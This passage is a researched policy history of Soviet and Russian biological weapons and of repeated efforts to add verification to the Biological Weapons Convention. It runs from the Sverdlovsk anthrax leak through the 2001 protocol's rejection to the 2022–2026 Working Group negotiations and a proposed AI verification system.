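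Geneticists later examined the bacteria in the victims' preserved tissue. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) placed one patient's strain in one of 12 known subgroups and identified a mutation that marked a new lineage. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the reconstructed genome resembled those of natural strains from Russia and showed no sign of genetic engineering. This is consistent with Leitenberg's statement that the Soviet stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains in 1990. But a natural strain could also come from a vaccine laboratory or a sick cow, so the genome is much weaker evidence of what happened than the map.

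### A leak is not proof of a weapon

The 1994 study established where the spores came from but not what the army was doing with them. Officials at Compound 19 told Russian journalists that in 1979 they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine and that they knew of no leak. If they had admitted the leak but still claimed to be working on a vaccine, which is a permitted purpose, the outbreak alone would not have proved that they were lying.

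Alibek told PBS Frontline that the accident happened because workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. However, he worked for Biopreparat, and Compound 19 belonged to the army. According to PBS Frontline, Western inspectors had never visited the compound.

Tracing the outbreak to its source took 15 years, although some of the evidence was easy to obtain. Meselson and his colleagues got the wind records from an archive in Colorado. The records were of little use without information about where the victims had been on 2 April, which the families and the KGB had in Sverdlovsk. Other governments had no right to go there and ask for it, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation by the UN Security Council. Meselson had asked for years to bring independent scientists to the city, but the first on-site study began only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

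### Gorbachev's denials

After defecting, Pasechnik could describe the purpose of the work to Western governments, which had lacked such a witness after the outbreak. In March 1990 Britain and the United States formally asked the Soviet government to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it with President Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times.

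Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents that researchers obtained in 2006 prove that he knew about it, although military officials also lied to him about the programme. The documents show that in November 1986 Soviet officials were already discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme. Destroying the stockpiles would have removed the evidence that was hardest to explain. Officials could have claimed a civilian or defensive purpose for all the remaining laboratories and plants, and the country could have rebuilt its stocks when it wanted to.

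The British and American governments had good intelligence but could not use it to make the Soviet Union open the programme. Gorbachev was also negotiating with them over nuclear weapons and the reunification of Germany, and he faced food shortages and independence movements at home. Leitenberg describes this as the weakest period of Gorbachev's rule. His generals were unlikely to give up a secret programme at his request, and he does not seem to have pressed them very hard.

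### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved at the end of the previous year, Russian President Boris Yeltsin came under American pressure and publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. He also admitted that the programme had continued in Russia until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge.

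Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief official in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak, but he gave no details. Later that year, the chairman of the committee Yeltsin had created to oversee chemical and biological disarmament said he doubted that the infection had come from the military facility.

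Yeltsin did not dismiss the officers either. After further defections, Britain and the United States concluded that the programme was still running in September 1992. That month they persuaded Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which, according to Leitenberg, committed it to open the defence ministry's biological weapons facilities. British and American teams visited civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in Britain and the United States.

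The three governments never agreed on visits to the military sites. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says caused the talks to fail between 1993 and 1996, and Yeltsin, who lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. When the talks ended, Britain and the United States had no other way to get into the laboratories.

Outsiders had more success with the civilian part of the programme because American and European aid paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to peaceful work. Leitenberg writes that these projects gave foreigners access and assurance that the facilities were now doing legitimate research and business. Biopreparat's scientists had lost most of their state funding, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. The army's three main biological laboratories did not take part and were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg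 gave evidence in 2014.

### Is there still a programme?

In April 2021 the American government stated outright for the first time that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme. The US State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025) repeats the finding and describes the Soviet programme as "absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia. It accuses Russia of violating both the ban in Article I and the duty in Article II to destroy what it inherited or convert it to peaceful use.

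The published evidence mostly concerns buildings and secrecy. Russia is renovating a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that worked on weapons in Soviet times. Russia has never mentioned its military biological sites in its annual reports to other BWC members, and it has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. An army that only wanted to defend itself against disease might also modernise a laboratory and keep the work secret, as the United States did with its germ factory in Nevada. The State Department says it may provide more information in classified form, so its full case may be stronger than the public one.

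Independent specialists have been more cautious. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories were continuing an offensive programme. Two years later, Zilinskas judged that parts of the Soviet programme survived and might become the basis of a new one. Both were troubled by a February 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin, shortly before returning to the presidency, listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Leaders rarely name a prohibited purpose in public, but Putin used only the one word, in a list that also included geophysical and psychophysical weapons, and never explained what he meant.

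Russia denies that it has an offensive programme. Zilinskas notes that since Putin first became president, senior officials have also claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law, which contradicts Yeltsin's admission. The State Department says it did not discuss the accusation with Russia in 2024.

A death in Siberia in 2026 revived some of the questions outsiders had asked about Sverdlovsk. A 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute died overnight on 1–2 October, and the authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026). Russian media reported she had caught pneumonic plague at work, but pro-government outlets soon deleted the story. Officials said she had died of pneumonia and tests had found none of the microbes she worked with.

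In *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, Young (2026) found that a researcher at the institute with the same surname and initial as the worker who died had recently co-written work on plague bacteria. That makes a laboratory infection possible, but plague also occurs naturally in the region, and pneumonia has many ordinary causes. The Soviet weapons programme had drawn on the country's anti-plague institutes, which still do important public health work. The reports about Irkutsk concerned a possible accident and did not allege that anyone there was developing weapons.

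The World Health Organization asked Russia to explain the conflicting reports, and the United States made a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026). On 8 October the regional governor announced that the preventive measures were over and that the woman's illness had been community-acquired pneumonia, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026).

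## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 without agreeing to let anyone into its laboratories. The treaty's negotiators doubted that inspectors could check a ban on germ weapons, and chose to adopt the ban without inspections. From 1991, members spent ten years trying to add declarations and visits to the treaty, until the United States rejected the plan in July 2001.

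### A ban that nobody could check

Britain presented a draft treaty on biological weapons to the disarmament committee in Geneva in July 1969. British officials thought verification in the usual sense was impossible, because medical laboratories need the same germs and equipment as a weapons programme. Governments therefore had to weigh the risk of cheating against the risk of having no ban at all. The draft did allow a state that suspected a germ attack on its territory to ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. Complaints about secret production would go to the Security Council.

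President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons that November made the choice easier for the United States. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the renunciation to a policy review Nixon had commissioned. American officials doubted that germ weapons, which act slowly and depend on the weather, added much to a nuclear arsenal. Since the United States had already decided to give up its own weapons whatever other countries did, it had little to lose from an unverified treaty that might restrain them.

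This reasoning assumed that a cheat would gain little. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed, since they were expanding their programme as they signed.

Other treaties of the period provided for checks, as Tuzmukhamedov points out. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American and Soviet governments used satellites and radar to check each other's missiles. Satellites could photograph missile silos but not the contents of a fermenter, so checking laboratories would have meant sending people, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. SIPRI nevertheless studied the idea in an experiment that involved visits to biological laboratories in several countries.

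The final text provided for even less verification than the British draft because it dropped the Secretary-General's investigations. France objected to the lack of verification and did not sign. It passed its own law against biological weapons instead and joined the treaty only in 1984.

### Consultation, complaint and voluntary reports

Article V of the BWC requires members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the treaty. They may do this directly or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN, but the article does not define these procedures. Under Article VI, a member may take a complaint and its evidence to the Security Council, which may then start an investigation.

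Cuba used the consultation procedure in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. Members met in Geneva and heard both sides, but could not reach a definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. When consultations failed to settle the matter, Russia became the first member to use Article VI. In the 15-member Security Council, only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

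Few governments believed Russia's accusation, so the vote does not prove that the Council would ignore a well-supported one. But the accuser has to present its evidence before anyone has inspected the suspected laboratory, and the accused state may have a veto.

To reduce suspicion, members agreed in 1986 to send each other annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, which they expanded in 1991. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons work. Members have a political commitment to send them but no legal duty, and in the early 2020s only about half did so in a typical year. Nobody checks the contents, and the United States left its three secret projects out of its reports.

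### What the experts of 1992 and 1993 found

The end of the Cold War and alarm about Iraq's biological weapons during the 1991 Gulf War revived interest in verification, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022). In September 1991, BWC members created a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired its four sessions in Geneva.

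The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts to Identify and Examine Potential Verification* (1993) assesses 21 verification measures. Twelve would take place away from the suspected site, such as reading scientific journals, collecting trade data and using satellites. The other nine, including interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff, would take place on site. The report considers how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate permitted from prohibited work, and whether it could resolve doubts. It also considers each measure's cost, its practical demands and the danger to research and trade secrets.

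The experts thought satellites or aircraft were unlikely to detect a violation, because biological work has few distinctive signs outside the building, though aircraft might help at an open-air test site. Sampling soil or water outside a facility would probably miss the relevant germs, and if it found some, it might be impossible to establish where they came from.

Declarations would give inspectors a baseline, but the experts doubted that any government would declare prohibited work. They thought omissions would be more useful, because other countries would have reason to question a government that left out a laboratory they already knew about.

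The experts then examined five combinations of measures, one of which joined declarations and shared information with satellite images and visual inspection. A satellite image might reveal a large building that a government had not declared, and an inspector could then go and see what was in it. Some weaknesses remained even when measures were combined, and some combinations created new ones. The group did not test every combination or propose a complete system.

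The report concluded that no single measure could conclusively distinguish permitted from prohibited activity. It found that some combinations of measures could provide useful information, and that some measures "would contribute to strengthening the effectiveness" of the treaty. These findings fell well short of the mandate, which was to find measures that could determine whether a state was making biological weapons. Supporters of a verification agreement could cite the report as proof that checks would help, but it also supported sceptics' argument that checks would not settle whether a state was complying.

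The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries said the inspections had not compromised commercial secrets, but the group wanted more work on how to protect them.

### The protocol of 2001

In 1994, a special conference of BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Its mandate called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The group met 24 times between 1995 and 2001, again with Tóth as chair. Delegates put disputed wording in square brackets, and in May 2001 the draft still had more than 1,200 pairs.

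Tóth had tried to break the deadlock on 30 March with a complete text of his own, about 210 pages long. He told delegates that he meant it to make all of them unhappy, according to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001).

Under chairman Tóth's text, each state would have declared its past weapons work once and, every year, its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, certain work with listed germs and toxins, and some production plants. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, note that the list of agents was explicitly not exhaustive, so like the CWC's Schedules it would have determined what states had to report, not what they could lawfully hold. Negotiators had argued about capping the quantities of germs in biodefence laboratories, but Tóth asked states only to declare approximate amounts.

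*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), by the same three British academics, sets out the limits on visits and includes a table comparing the chairman's text with the CWC.

| Feature | CWC | Chairman's text |
|---|---|---|
| Routine declarations | Scheduled chemicals above set amounts; larger makers of unlisted organic chemicals | Biodefence, high-security laboratories, some work with listed agents, some production plants |
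| Number of declared sites | 5,502 at the end of 2024 | About 2,500, by a 1999 estimate |
| Failure to declare | No special procedure | Measures to ensure that states submit declarations |
| Routine visits | Check declarations and look for diversion or undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals | Check that declarations are consistent |
| Length of a routine visit | Up to 96 hours at Schedule 2 sites and 24 hours at Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites | Up to two days, with no more than four visitors |
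| Yearly limit per country | Up to 20 for Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites together; no national limit for Schedules 1 and 2 | Seven randomly selected visits |
| Doubts about a declaration | Requests for clarification | Letters, then a meeting, then if necessary a clarification visit |
| Suspected violation | Challenge inspection, or investigation of alleged use | Investigation of a facility, or field investigation |

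The protocol copied the CWC's structure but required less of the teams making routine visits. They could not have relied on a material balance, which is of little use for germs because they multiply.

The CWC has no direct equivalent of clarification visits and offers little between an exchange of letters and a challenge inspection. Clarification visits might have been more useful than the random visits, since a government could have asked about one puzzling laboratory without formally accusing anyone.

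### Would the protocol have caught a cheat?

On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued first that the protocol would not detect or deter a secret weapons programme. He said that almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. States would declare only a few of them, and visitors would see only a random sample of those. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, and he considered these countries the least likely to be making weapons.

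Pearson and colleagues, who supported the protocol, replied that negotiators had always intended to list only the most relevant of the capable laboratories. National surveys suggested that there were few of these. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them.

Both counts could be right. Mahley counted places where somebody could make a weapon, while the surveys covered places that a state would have to declare. A government that wanted to cheat could use any of the thousands of sites in Mahley's count that it would not have to declare. Even declared sites would rarely be visited. Pearson and colleagues estimated that 3.6 per cent of sites would receive a random visit each year, which means an average of almost 28 years between visits to any one site.

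However, the United States had accepted similar odds for chemicals. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would visit each maker of unlisted organic chemicals once every 32 years on average. The CWC partly makes up for this by requiring much more frequent visits to Schedule 1 and 2 sites, which handle particular chemicals that a weapons programme would need. Biology has no such bottleneck, so Mahley's distinction between the two fields is sound on this point.

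His claim about inspections in general went too far. He said that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". He was right that they would not provide complete information. But UNSCOM's inspectors, who had much stronger powers than the protocol would have given anyone, helped to extract Iraq's admission of an offensive programme in 1995, which suggests that more intrusive inspections do reveal more.

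The protocol's field investigations could also have helped after a suspicious outbreak. Meselson's team could not start work in Sverdlovsk until 13 years after the anthrax deaths. With a right to investigate, experts might have got there while the evidence was fresh.

Pearson and colleagues conceded that a state contemplating a weapons programme would probably stay out of the protocol for fear of exposure. In that case, the visits would mainly have reassured law-abiding members about each other. Refusing to join might have drawn attention to a state, but many governments take years to join treaties for innocent reasons.

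### The risk to biodefence secrets

Mahley also objected that declarations and visits could reveal how the United States protected itself against germ weapons. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose. If sensitive laboratories could be left out of the declarations, a cheat could hide weapons work in the same way, but including them all would put too much at risk.

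The United States had itself pressed for many of the exclusions. Rissanen reports that it wanted states to declare only biodefence research and development, whereas others thought the line between defence and offence was so thin that states should declare everything. Tóth's compromise also covered testing and evaluation. It would have required full declarations for laboratories with more than 15 staff working on subjects such as how germs cause disease or spread through the air. Countries with few such laboratories would instead have declared their largest ones. Smaller laboratories would have needed only a brief entry, with no follow-up visits. The European Union regretted that the text covered only some relevant activities, and France wanted it to go further and perhaps include production.

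Pearson, a former head of the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, and his colleagues pointed out that the text did not require any state to reveal its vulnerabilities. Other countries with biodefence programmes had accepted the terms. Spain and Australia had held practice visits at biodefence facilities and reported the results to the group in 2000.

Those countries had smaller programmes, and they may have had less to hide. Six weeks after Mahley spoke, the *New York Times* revealed the three secret American projects. A declaration covering research, development and testing might have forced the government to disclose them. Mahley did not refer to the projects, and the White House apparently did not know about all of them, so they may not have influenced the decision. The projects show that American fears of disclosure had a basis, but also why other countries wanted declarations,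 since a suspicious government would want to know about work of this kind.

### Drug companies and chemical companies

The United States also feared that inspections would harm its companies. Mahley argued that a visitor could learn valuable information just by seeing a plant's capacity, which indicates the size of its market, or the layout of its equipment. A firm could cover these up, but a rival or a hostile government might then claim that it was hiding weapons work. The firm could disprove the accusation only by revealing its secrets, and the accusation might already have damaged its reputation.

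Governments had tested part of this argument. Between 1996 and 2000, they reported nine practice visits to vaccine, pharmaceutical and other industrial plants, in addition to the two at biodefence facilities. The hosts included Austria, Germany, Iran and Switzerland. According to Pearson and colleagues, the visits showed that the risk to secrets was minimal. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that CWC inspections had not compromised sensitive information, and that he was confident of protecting it equally well in biological inspections.

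The practice visits are good evidence that a prepared company can protect itself from cooperative visitors, but weaker evidence that it can protect itself from a visitor secretly working for a competitor. They did not test whether visitors could find a hidden weapons programme, because none of the hosts was trying to conceal one.

Pearson and colleagues added that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already carried out about 22,000 inspections a year, compared with a maximum of seven random visits under the protocol. This comparison counters the complaint about the burden on industry but not the one about secrecy, since FDA inspectors are American officials and the protocol's visitors would have included foreigners.

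The American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits, although it was more willing to accept investigations of a specific suspicion. Revill and colleagues report that drug and biotechnology companies feared theft of commercial information. A drug may be worth billions, and a rival could copy the process with a few cells of the strain that produces the drug.

By contrast, American chemical companies had supported the CWC by advising its negotiators, taking part in trial inspections and urging the Senate to ratify it. Revill and colleagues quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, who attributes this support partly to "historical guilt" about the industry's role in chemical warfare; drug companies had no comparable history.

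Guilt is probably only part of the explanation. The CWC restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so American chemical firms stood to lose customers if their government did not join. They had also helped write inspection rules they could accept. The drug industry saw little to gain from the protocol, and its opposition gave the American government a domestic reason to reject even the modest visits in Tóth's text.

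### Objections from other governments

The United States was nearly alone in rejecting the draft protocol outright. In the days before Mahley's statement, delegations speaking for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the draft as the basis for a final decision. The Arms Control Association had argued that it was generous to Washington on every point Washington considered critical. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the original BWC talks, acknowledged the protocol's flaws but thought completing it would make the United States safer, according to a summary published with Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

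Governments had agreed to work from the new text, but several objected to it. In May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had called for a return to the older draft with all its brackets. China disliked the proposals on clarification visits and on how to authorise investigations. Russia wanted definitions of key terms, which other governments feared would create loopholes in Article I.

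The deepest disagreement was about trade. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to guarantee access to biotechnology and let them challenge refusals to export equipment. Some wanted to abolish separate export-control arrangements such as the Australia Group, through which governments informally coordinate controls on dual-use goods. Mahley called any such weakening of export controls unacceptable. As Pearson and colleagues pointed out in reply, Tóth's text did not abolish these controls, and it required every member to regulate transfers. Mahley was therefore partly objecting to other delegations' demands rather than to the text itself.

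The talks might have failed even without the American decision, because the group needed consensus and these disputes were still open with only weeks left. After the American statement, nobody had much reason to make the remaining concessions. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and members suspended the conference for a year. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since, and members did not set up another group to work on verification until 2022.

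### Technical and political reasons

The technical objection to inspections was strong in 1969 and still strong in 2001. Germs multiply, weapons work needs no rare ingredients, and a small team can do that work in what looks like an ordinary laboratory. Most Western governments had accepted this objection by the end of the talks. Revill and colleagues note that these governments had stopped promising "verification" and spoke instead of enhancing confidence in compliance.

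That objection does not explain why the United States turned down every version of the protocol. American officials had known the biology for years when they called for binding declarations and on-site visits in 1994. In July 1998 they joined 28 other states in supporting declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation. The technical problems changed little over the next three years, but a new administration under President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and ordered a policy review. At the spring session the American delegation hardly spoke. Mahley said, correctly, that his government had raised the same concerns since 1995, but until 2001 it had used them to bargain over the details rather than to reject the whole approach.

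Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug industries, but drew a different conclusion from the same science. The protocol's defeat therefore probably had a political explanation. The American government judged that a modest gain in confidence did not justify even a small risk to its biodefence programme and its companies, and trade disputes made a compromise even harder.

The protocol probably would have improved on Articles V and VI, even if it could not have proved compliance. A factory like Biopreparat's could have passed a two-day visit by showing its genuine medicines. But its owners would have had to declare the site, explain it every year and answer questions about it. A government would also have been legally obliged to accept an investigation, which it can refuse under the BWC alone.

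## Efforts since 2022 to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States acknowledged that its defence department had helped fund laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens. The dispute was over the purpose of the work, and the BWC had no inspectors who could establish it for the other members.

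### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The American money came from a programme to reduce biological threats in former Soviet countries. Under a 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry, the programme paid to secure germ collections and improve the detection of outbreaks. Russia alleged this was a cover for weapons research. Its evidence included project documents, an American patent for a drone that could release infected mosquitoes, and a letter in which a Ukrainian company asked a Turkish manufacturer about fitting an aerosol sprayer to a drone.

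This evidence fell far short of proof. A patent for a device does not prove that a laboratory in Ukraine built it, and farmers also use aerosol sprayers. Russia also argued that the types and amounts of germs in the laboratories did not suit peaceful work. That is the right test under Article I, but there was no agreed figure to compare the stocks with.

BWC members held formal consultations in Geneva in August and September 2022. Russia asked questions, the United States and Ukraine answered them, and the members could not agree on a conclusion. In October Russia complained to the Security Council and proposed a commission of inquiry made up of all 15 Council members, including itself and the United States, which it had accused. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to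 investigate.

The proposal needed nine votes and received two, so it would have failed even without a veto. That was reasonable because the accusation was weak, but it left Ukraine and the United States without an independent finding in their favour, and Russia kept repeating the charge. Under the CWC, a government facing such an accusation can invite OPCW inspectors and publish their report, but the BWC has no inspectors.

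### The Working Group of 2022

Less than four weeks after the vote, BWC members met for their review conference. The United States, which had rejected the draft protocol in 2001, had softened its position. In 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, an American under secretary of state, had proposed a working group on measures that could "enhance assurance of compliance", according to CBW Events, a service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie. Other delegations wanted negotiations on a new agreement.

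The conference agreed to set up a Working Group open to all members. Its seven topics are international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance after an attack, and the treaty's institutions and finances. The conference president, the Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, later said that the main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock and putting verification back on the agenda, according to a United Nations transcript.

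The group received 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, and members urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It decides by consensus, so any member can block the result, a power only five states have at the Security Council.

The conference also asked the group to work out how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one of which would review scientific developments. In the version under negotiation in 2026, members would nominate experts to a large review group, and a reporting committee of up to 25 would write up the findings. The experts would act in a personal capacity, and temporary groups could study urgent subjects.

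The other mechanism would help members obtain equipment, training and knowledge for peaceful biology, which Article X of the treaty encourages them to share. It would have an advisory group, a smaller steering group and a fund that relies on voluntary contributions. Some delegations regard the two mechanisms as a political bargain and want them to have equal prominence, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

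### Who wants what

Most delegations support the overall package. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August 2026 session and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. The United States supports a new group on verification but has also held up parts of the text. These are some of the positions that Guthrie recorded in 2026:

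| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad; keep peaceful cooperation separate from emergency aid; limit observers' right to speak |
| Iran | Refer specifically to Article X in the text on trade; replace stronger praise for China's biosecurity guidelines with "take note" |
| United States | Confine talks on verification to Articles I and II; question references to legally binding measures; oppose money from donors that are not BWC members |
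| China | Keep at least an acknowledgement of its guidelines; refer specifically to Article X |
| India | Apply any verification equally to all members |
| Netherlands | Allow the European Union to contribute to the cooperation fund |

Russia's proposal on laboratories abroad would turn its 2022 accusation into a general reporting rule. The idea is defensible, since a state could otherwise place sensitive work in another country and leave it out of its own annual report. It is less appealing coming from Russia, which did not open its own military laboratories to British and American teams in the 1990s.

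The United States wants verification to focus on Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which requires members to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Some other delegations want to verify compliance with "all provisions", including Article X, which might require a verification body to judge whether rich countries share enough biotechnology. Others pointed out that the treaty contains further prohibitions outside Articles I and II, such as Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons.

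Negotiations are slowest on trade. On 21 August 2026, delegates discussed a sentence calling for national rules on transfers to be consistent with the convention. According to a United Nations transcript, they disagreed over whether to add the words "including inter alia Article 10". Belarus, China, Cuba and Iran wanted to add them, while France, Germany and Japan preferred to leave them out because a reference to the convention already covers all its articles.

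The United States then offered to accept the words if another paragraph encouraged aid for carrying out the whole treaty, including Article III. Cuba and China rejected this, and Iran asked for more time. Iran then proposed a new paragraph under which members would not use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, sent everyone back to small groups, and the sentence was still unresolved when the session ended.

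The phrase matters because exporters use Article III to justify refusing a sale, while importers cite Article X to demand it. A fermenter could serve either a vaccine plant or a weapons programme, so the exporter has to judge the buyer's purpose without help from inspectors. Better verification might ease this dispute by giving exporters more confidence in their customers. But the verification talks require consensus, so the dispute can also stop them.

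### What the draft report would require

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (1 October 2025 version) devotes 12 paragraphs to compliance and verification. They recommend that the 2027 review conference set up another working group, this one solely for those two topics. None of the paragraphs would oblige a member to declare a laboratory or admit a visitor.

The new group's task would be to "develop with a view to establishing" concrete measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". It would discuss:

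- inspections and other checks at a site, and checks from a distance;
- mandatory declarations, and how they would fit with the existing voluntary reports;
- scientific developments that could make verification easier or harder;
- combinations of measures that might produce better evidence together;
- a permanent organisation to run the system;
- rapid investigations of suspected violations;
- training experts in every region.

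Under the draft, the measures should provide timely and "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" without harming national security, intellectual property or economic development. The United States cited the same interests as reasons for rejecting the 2001 protocol. The draft leaves the new group to reconcile them with the need for evidence of compliance.

Much of the list also overlaps with the work of the government experts of 1992 and 1993. The proposed mandate is somewhat stronger than theirs because the new group would develop measures instead of only assessing them. It is weaker than the 1994 mandate of the Ad Hoc Group, which was to negotiate a binding agreement. The 1994 mandate still legally exists, and the draft states that the new group would not replace it.

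The other commitments are modest too. Members would "continue to explore" a permanent organisation for the treaty. The October draft would have enlarged the Implementation Support Unit from four staff to seven, though by February 2026 delegates had left the number blank. Countries that struggle to complete their annual reports could submit them in stages. Members could also voluntarily hold trial inspections with industry and share the results, as several did in the 1990s.

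The draft is in effect an agreement to keep discussing verification. The October text proposes 20 days of meetings a year but leaves the years blank. The new group would work by consensus and report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. If that conference approved a binding agreement, governments would normally still have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that joined. A state that began a weapons programme in 2027 could therefore expect no BWC inspections for at least five years.

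The draft still has some merit. No group has had a mandate dedicated to BWC verification since the Ad Hoc Group stopped meeting in 2001, and Guthrie found a clear consensus in February 2026 that members should create one. Governments that disagree about inspections could test particular proposals in such a group, and the draft explicitly states that voluntary reports are no substitute for verification. But members probably agreed easily because the text postpones every decision that divides them.

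One of those decisions is whether verification has to be legally binding. Some delegations argue that no effective system could be voluntary. Others accept that the core must be binding but want to add voluntary measures. Both camps can accept the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". After an attempt to improve the wording in February 2026, the Dutch diplomat Bastiaan Blaauw reported that the chair's original paragraph was still the best basis for further work.

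### The compromise built on Article I

In August 2026 the Netherlands resolved part of the dispute over scope by replacing two contested sub-paragraphs on what the new group should discuss with three that follow the structure of Article I. The first deals with prohibited activities, the second with agents and toxins, including their quantities, and the third with equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch delegate explained that the text was deliberately general, so as not to prescribe what the experts should discuss. Nobody objected to the change.

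The compromise implicitly brings the general-purpose criterion into the proposed talks. Guthrie observed in February that diplomats rarely mention the criterion directly, although analysts consider it central to judging compliance. Under the August text, the new group could hardly avoid discussing how much of an agent is too much and which equipment is suspicious, questions that Iraq's growth media and American biodefence had already raised.

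Delegates had not answered those questions. They had reused wording from the treaty that every member accepted when it joined, which is presumably why nobody objected. The Ad Hoc Group never agreed on quantity thresholds for germs, and setting them is no easier now. The third sub-paragraph may be more useful than the second, since a spray tank or a bomb casing can be evidence of purpose when a flask of bacteria is not.

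The agreement is also provisional. Delegates accept individual paragraphs on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report. If they do not, no government is bound by the paragraphs it accepted.

### The American proposal for an AI verification system

President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what information the system would analyse, who would operate it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

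The idea has barely featured in the negotiations. Guthrie's daily reports on the August 2026 session describe American interventions on binding measures, donors and the selection of experts, but no proposal for an AI system. Artificial intelligence came up mainly as a threat. Meyer opened the session by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used it to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The draft report does leave room for the American idea, because the new group would study technologies that might make new kinds of verification possible.

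An AI system could probably do some of the remote checks that the experts of 1993 had in mind. It could compare scientific papers in many languages with members' annual reports and look for laboratories that publish on dangerous germs but appear in no report. It could also search trade records for purchases that do not fit a declared purpose. In Iraq, UNSCOM's analysts did this by hand when they compared 39 tonnes of growth media with what the hospitals used.

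The software could only analyse the data it was given. Roughly half of BWC members send annual reports, companies keep much of their trade data private, and secret laboratories do not publish their weapons work. UNSCOM had its figures because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to cooperate, and better analysis would not have obtained them from a government that was free to refuse.

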